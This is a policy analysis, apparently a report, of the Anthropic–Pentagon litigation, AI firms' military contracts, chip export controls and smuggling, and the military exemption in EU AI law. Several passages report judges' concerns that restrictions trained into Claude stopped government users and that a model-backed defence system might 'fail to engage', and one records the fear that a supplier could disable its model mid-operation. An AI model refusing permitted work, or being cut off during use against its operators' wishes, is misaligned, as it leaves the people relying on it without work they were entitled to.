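The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties.

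On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The law in this case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as explaining that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) also cited occasions when restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

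The difference in the laws can explain why the courts disagreed about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Both courts had evidence that the Pentagon went on negotiating after Anthropic had criticised its demands in public. The appeals court took this as a sign that officials were not retaliating, while Lin thought it showed that they did not really believe the company was a saboteur.

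Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", and that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to National Law Review, the majority's reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software firm's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

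The majority's reasoning puts suppliers in a difficult position, because a contractual promise is hard to enforce and the judges saw danger in the possibility that a limit trained into the model would work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

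On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have published a decision by early December. Until it does, the upheld designation applies and contractors must keep Claude out of their defence work.

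### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines and adds a third against high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select their own targets, this clause may rule out very little.

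OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording does not have this effect and that 150 years of Supreme Court precedent contradict OpenAI's reading. The disagreement matters because Trump has since ordered a rewrite of the directive.

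The company's technical limits look stronger. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs filters that it can update, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the users. Cloud-only access excludes one kind of autonomous weapon, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a model in a distant data centre. It would not physically prevent a boat in contact with its base from taking orders from the model, so the filters and the staff would have to help prevent that. Amodei reportedly called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, though he is a competitor and was writing hours after losing the Pentagon's business.

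On paper, OpenAI has more power over a system in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable its model during an operation. The Pentagon accepted that risk from OpenAI, which suggests that it cared more about the supplier's attitude than about the technology.

Google's terms, agreed in April, are looser. The Next Web quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google must help to modify its safety settings if the government asks, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports critics' view that commitments like Google's and OpenAI's rely on language that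 isn't legally binding. More than 580 Google employees had urged the company to refuse the deal. Google did drop out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, but others could still build the model it licensed into weapons.

*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* names eight companies that have agreed to let the department use their products in classified settings for "lawful operational use". They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models.

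### Would a supplier's limit calm a crisis?

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and it is not bound by military deadlines. By refusing to allow its use, the supplier could keep a poorly tested system out of a standoff even after officials had waived their own review. This second check is useful now that the Pentagon has halved the staff of its independent testing office.

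However, the check works only if every capable supplier refuses.

chance that all suppliers refuse = (chance that one refuses)^number of suppliers

If eight suppliers are each 80% likely to refuse a particular use, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. For an even chance that the armed force finds no seller, each firm would have to be about 92% likely to refuse. The calculation assumes that the firms decide independently, which probably overstates the chance that all of them refuse, because other firms have more reason to agree after watching Anthropic lose its government business.

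Replacement software may also be worse. If the patrol boats in the earlier example had to replace software that mislabels one contact in 10,000 with software that mislabels one in 5,000, the chance of an escalation in a 30-day standoff would rise from about 14% to about 26%. The Pentagon's ban could have a similar effect well beyond autonomous weapons, because it also covers the intelligence analysis and planning that Anthropic did not object to.

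Anthropic's two restrictions did not address most of the escalation risk. They allowed Claude to analyse intelligence, help plan operations and support cyberattacks, which is the kind of work it did in the Maven system during the war on Iran. The Cato Institute connects the dispute to simulated nuclear crises like those described earlier, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop a general from asking a model for options and taking the first one. OpenAI's third red line comes closest to covering this, but the contract applies it only to decisions that already require a person's approval.

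In a crisis, the government that had agreed to the limit would put pressure on it. MeriTalk reports that when Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the designation in April 2026, the judges refused, partly because they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Granting exceptions in real time would not help much either, because a company lawyer would know less about the standoff than the officer requesting the exception, and would have strong reasons to agree.

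A limit built into the model would work without anyone having to answer a phone call, but its effect on the risk of escalation would depend on what the model refused to do. If it refused to direct an attack on a coastguard cutter, officers would have to make the decision themselves, which would probably lower the risk. If it refused to assess whether a missile warning was real, they would lose information when they most needed it. Katsas's worry about a system that fails to engage is therefore reasonable, especially for missile defences, although thorough testing before delivery should reveal many such refusals.

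Contract limits would probably do little to reassure a rival state, which can't see which firm's model a drone is running or whether the Pentagon is keeping to the contract. It could learn from the public quarrel, however, that the Pentagon had refused to promise a supplier that it would not build fully autonomous weapons with the supplier's model.

### Who should set the limits?

Michael has called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but not a company's chief executive. Rules set by suppliers would also depend on which firm won the contract. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief in support of the Pentagon, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that armed forces face real uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it.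 Amodei concedes part of the point, since he accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Amodei replies that where mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The gap is wider for weapons, because Congress had still not passed binding limits on them by early December. A commentary in Lawfare agrees with Michael that a defence secretary and a chief executive should not settle these rules between themselves, but concludes that Congress should write them. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, calls the quarrel needless because American policy and law already require human responsibility for the use of force. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved it.

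The democratic objection is stronger against Anthropic's restriction on surveillance of citizens than against its restriction on letting models choose targets. Whether a government should watch its own citizens is a political choice, and a company that forbids it is taking a side, however good its reasons. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly an engineering question. An AI company that says its product is not ready for a particular use is no more making defence policy than an aircraft manufacturer that states a maximum load.

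The engineering argument is also temporary, because a supplier that objects only to unreliable weapons would have no reason to keep the limit once its models passed the tests. But two fleets of reliable autonomous boats could still return each other's fire faster than anyone could stop them.

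## Do export controls and civilian AI law reduce the danger?

A government can forbid every firm under its jurisdiction to sell, while a company that refuses to sell withholds only its own product. States use export controls to deny a particular rival the hardware it needs and to slow the spread of a weapon to states that don't yet have it.

Slowing the spread of weaponised AI matters for escalation because the number of possible confrontations grows faster than the number of states that have it. If ten states own armed autonomous boats, there are 45 pairs of states whose boats could meet. If twenty own them, there are 190. Most pairs have no quarrel, so these figures don't measure how likely a confrontation is.

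Denying hardware to a rival is less clearly helpful. A navy without good chips might leave the decision to fire with its officers, which would slow an exchange of fire. But it might also field worse software and fire by mistake on the state that imposed the export ban.

### The American rules on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, describes the chips as "critical for military advantage".

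Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best, case by case. Shipments may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and buyers must screen their own customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, 2026). Buyers must also certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes (The Next Web, *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*).

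China has been the more reluctant party. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a fear in Beijing that buying H200s would deepen China's dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

On 16 November 2026, BIS acted against another way around its controls, in which Chinese firms rented computing power from data centres abroad that held chips they could not import. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the centre will give firms from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)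 puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Operators who already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had supported a bill that would have them do so, which Congress has not passed.

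The limit also lets a renter use a lot of computing power. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 13 months. European law presumes that a model trained with more operations than that could pose systemic risks. Training software to recognise ships takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with the rest coming from legal imports and Chinese factories. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because documented cases account for only about 300,000 and the rest of the estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

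Court cases show how some chips may have been smuggled to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* summarises an indictment alleging that three men diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and fooled inspectors with replicas. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes a surveillance video of someone using a hair dryer to peel serial-number labels off server boxes. The allegations remain unproven, but anyone verifying a treaty by counting chips should expect similar tricks.

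None of these figures shows what reached the Chinese armed forces. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and traced a network of 374 companies. The buyers included groups working on simulations of nuclear explosions, war games and cyber operations, according to *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron). Some of the records predate the controls, and a tender does not prove delivery. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which Washington blacklisted in 2001 over alleged missile work, bought two H200s for about $123,000 in October 2026. It had also rented servers that each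 held eight H200s. The records do not show where the chips came from.

These quantities are tiny. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson saying it would be "silly" to think China's military relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when it had millions of domestic chips to spare. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. But if the argument is right, export controls can do little to hold back military software that needs little computing power, which includes most software for finding targets.

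Open-weight models make small quantities of chips more useful. Thubron cites analysts who warn that a single server can be enough to adapt such a model for military research. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had turned Meta's Llama into an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not take the model back.

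The Chinese army also buys models that others have trained on American chips or on the outputs of American models, as ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* found in thousands of its procurement documents. A buyer could therefore truthfully certify that it had no military use for its H200 chips and later sell the army a model trained on them.

China is considering its own limits on AI exports. A draft described in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* would ban exports of AI agents designed for national defence and could restrict models with two trillion parameters or more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds that size. Such a rule could slow only the spread of later models.

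### Missiles, drones and their parts

The closest precedent for controlling autonomous weapons is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 governments founded in 1987. It now has 35 members, including Russia but not China. Under this informal agreement, members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

The regime had some success with missiles. Export restrictions and American pressure helped end Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. Its record on armed drones is worse. The American Reaper exceeded the threshold, and for years the United States sold armed Reapers only to Britain, while China began selling its own armed drones. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, who studied the spread of armed drones up to 2019, found that only the United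 States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011 and that many of the states that followed bought from China. Non-democracies became much more likely to acquire them once China was selling. The United States then relaxed its interpretation of the regime, and in September 2025 it said it would treat large drones like crewed aircraft.

American restraint probably delayed some purchases by a few years. It also meant that the United States lost its influence over how the buyers used their drones, since a state that buys from China does not depend on Washington for spare parts.

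Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so it was never subject to the Missile Technology Control Regime's presumption of denial, which covers drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Azerbaijan used TB2s and Israeli drones in 2020 to win back territory from Armenian forces in six weeks. Cheap, effective drones may have made Azerbaijan more willing to start that war, though it had wanted the land back for decades. Canada stopped exporting the TB2's camera during the fighting, and Turkey replaced it with one of its own.

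Export controls on parts are weaker still. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia but not China, lists dual-use goods that members should license for export, but each member decides whether to approve a sale. When Ukrainian investigators took apart an Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drone that had crashed in 2022, they found 52 electronic components, 40 of them apparently from American companies. Many such parts are ordinary chips that also go into cars and appliances. Russia and Ukraine both build small drones with Chinese motors, cameras and batteries, and have continued to do so despite the limits China has placed on exporting them since 2023.

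Export controls work best on items that are large or made in few factories, such as ballistic missiles and the most advanced chips. They work less well on a cheap drone that runs a small open-weight model, because it contains no such parts.

### Would a slower rival be a safer one?

McGuire makes the fullest case that holding China back would reduce the danger. He estimates that the United States leads by about eight months and that much tighter controls could widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep an agreement because it expected to be caught cheating. Some of this is plausible, because states do bargain harder for limits on weapons they lack.

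But a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to act early. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points to each, an uneasy peace gives each 50, and a war takes 20 from each. A state with an even chance of winning can expect 30 points from a war now. If a growing gap in AI cut its chance to 30%, it could expect only 10 from a later war.

value of waiting = 50 × chance that peace lasts + 10 × chance of a later war

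Attacking now is worth 30 points, which is better than waiting only if the state thinks a later war is more likely than not. Without the gap, a later war would also be worth 30 points, so waiting would never be worse. The gap therefore does little harm in calm years and the most harm in a crisis, when war begins to look inevitable.

In 1941, Japan's leaders chose to attack while they still had fuel. The United States, which had supplied most of their oil, had cut them off, and they had reserves for perhaps two years. Chip controls give China a weaker reason to attack, because its ships and missiles work without H200s, and nobody has measured how much a gap in AI would change the outcome of a war.

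A wide American lead would also add to the fear that pushes a nuclear-armed state towards launching on warning, whatever its chances in a conventional war. Taiwan is a further complication because its factories make Nvidia's chips. One contributor to the DigiChina forum observes that buying H200s would tie China's AI industry more closely to supply chains that run through the island. Cutting China off from the chips loosens that tie and so weakens one of China's reasons to avoid a war there.

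So far, China has responded to the controls by building up its own industry and retaliating in trade. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers are on course to take nearly 80% of the domestic market for AI servers in 2026, while the foreign share falls to 21% from 34% a year earlier. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths a month later, and both sides then shelved the measures. There is therefore strong evidence that controls push a rival to build its own supply, but none yet that they have brought an attack closer. As Chinese chips improve, American controls will delay China less, and they should also give Beijing less reason to hurry into an attack.

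### Chips and safety talks

China has linked AI safety to US chip controls, but not consistently. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, its officials tied progress on safety to the United States unwinding those controls, according to former Biden officials. In September 2026, the AI talks that set up the incident channel took place within trade negotiations, where such a bargain would have been easy to propose. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that nobody raised export controls in the AI discussion. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Beijing has become more confident in its own chips.

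The link soon reappeared in milder form. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October China's commerce ministry protested against an American order barring civilian federal agencies from using Chinese AI, and in the same statement urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue. In November the ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. Safety talks also arouse suspicion, as chip controls do. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) notes a warning from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that such talks could become another attempt to contain China.

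The dispute has not made agreement impossible. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on human involvement. However, Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks the prospects for safety talks have probably worsened since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. The main reason, in Guo's view, is that Beijing no longer knows whom to talk to in the divided American government.

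### Why civilian AI law stops at the barracks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep logs, test for accuracy and let a person stop the system. It names automation bias as a risk that human overseers must be able to guard against. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though police can be exempt.

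The EU AI Act does not apply to software that proposes targets for missiles. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble says international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

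The EU AI Act exempts AI systems only when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a firm sells the same image-recognition system to farmers and to an army, the Act still applies to the civilian product. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents, so an army that adapts one starts from a better-tested product. However, these tests do not cover how the model advises a general in a standoff, and the Act does not cover the army's own modifications. Defence ministries could partly make up for this by writing the civilian requirements for logs and oversight into their contracts.

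The EU's European Defence Fund also may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. A boat that chose which ships to attack might still qualify for funding, and member states can pay for the excluded weapons with their own money.

Export licensing comes closest to addressing escalation. Rules that EU governments adopted in 2008 require them to refuse exports of military equipment if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use it aggressively against another country or to assert a territorial claim by force. An official reviewing an application to sell armed patrol boats to a state with a disputed reef would have to consider that risk, which the AI Act does not cover. But each government judges the risk for itself, and a buyer that EU governments turn down can try Turkey or China.
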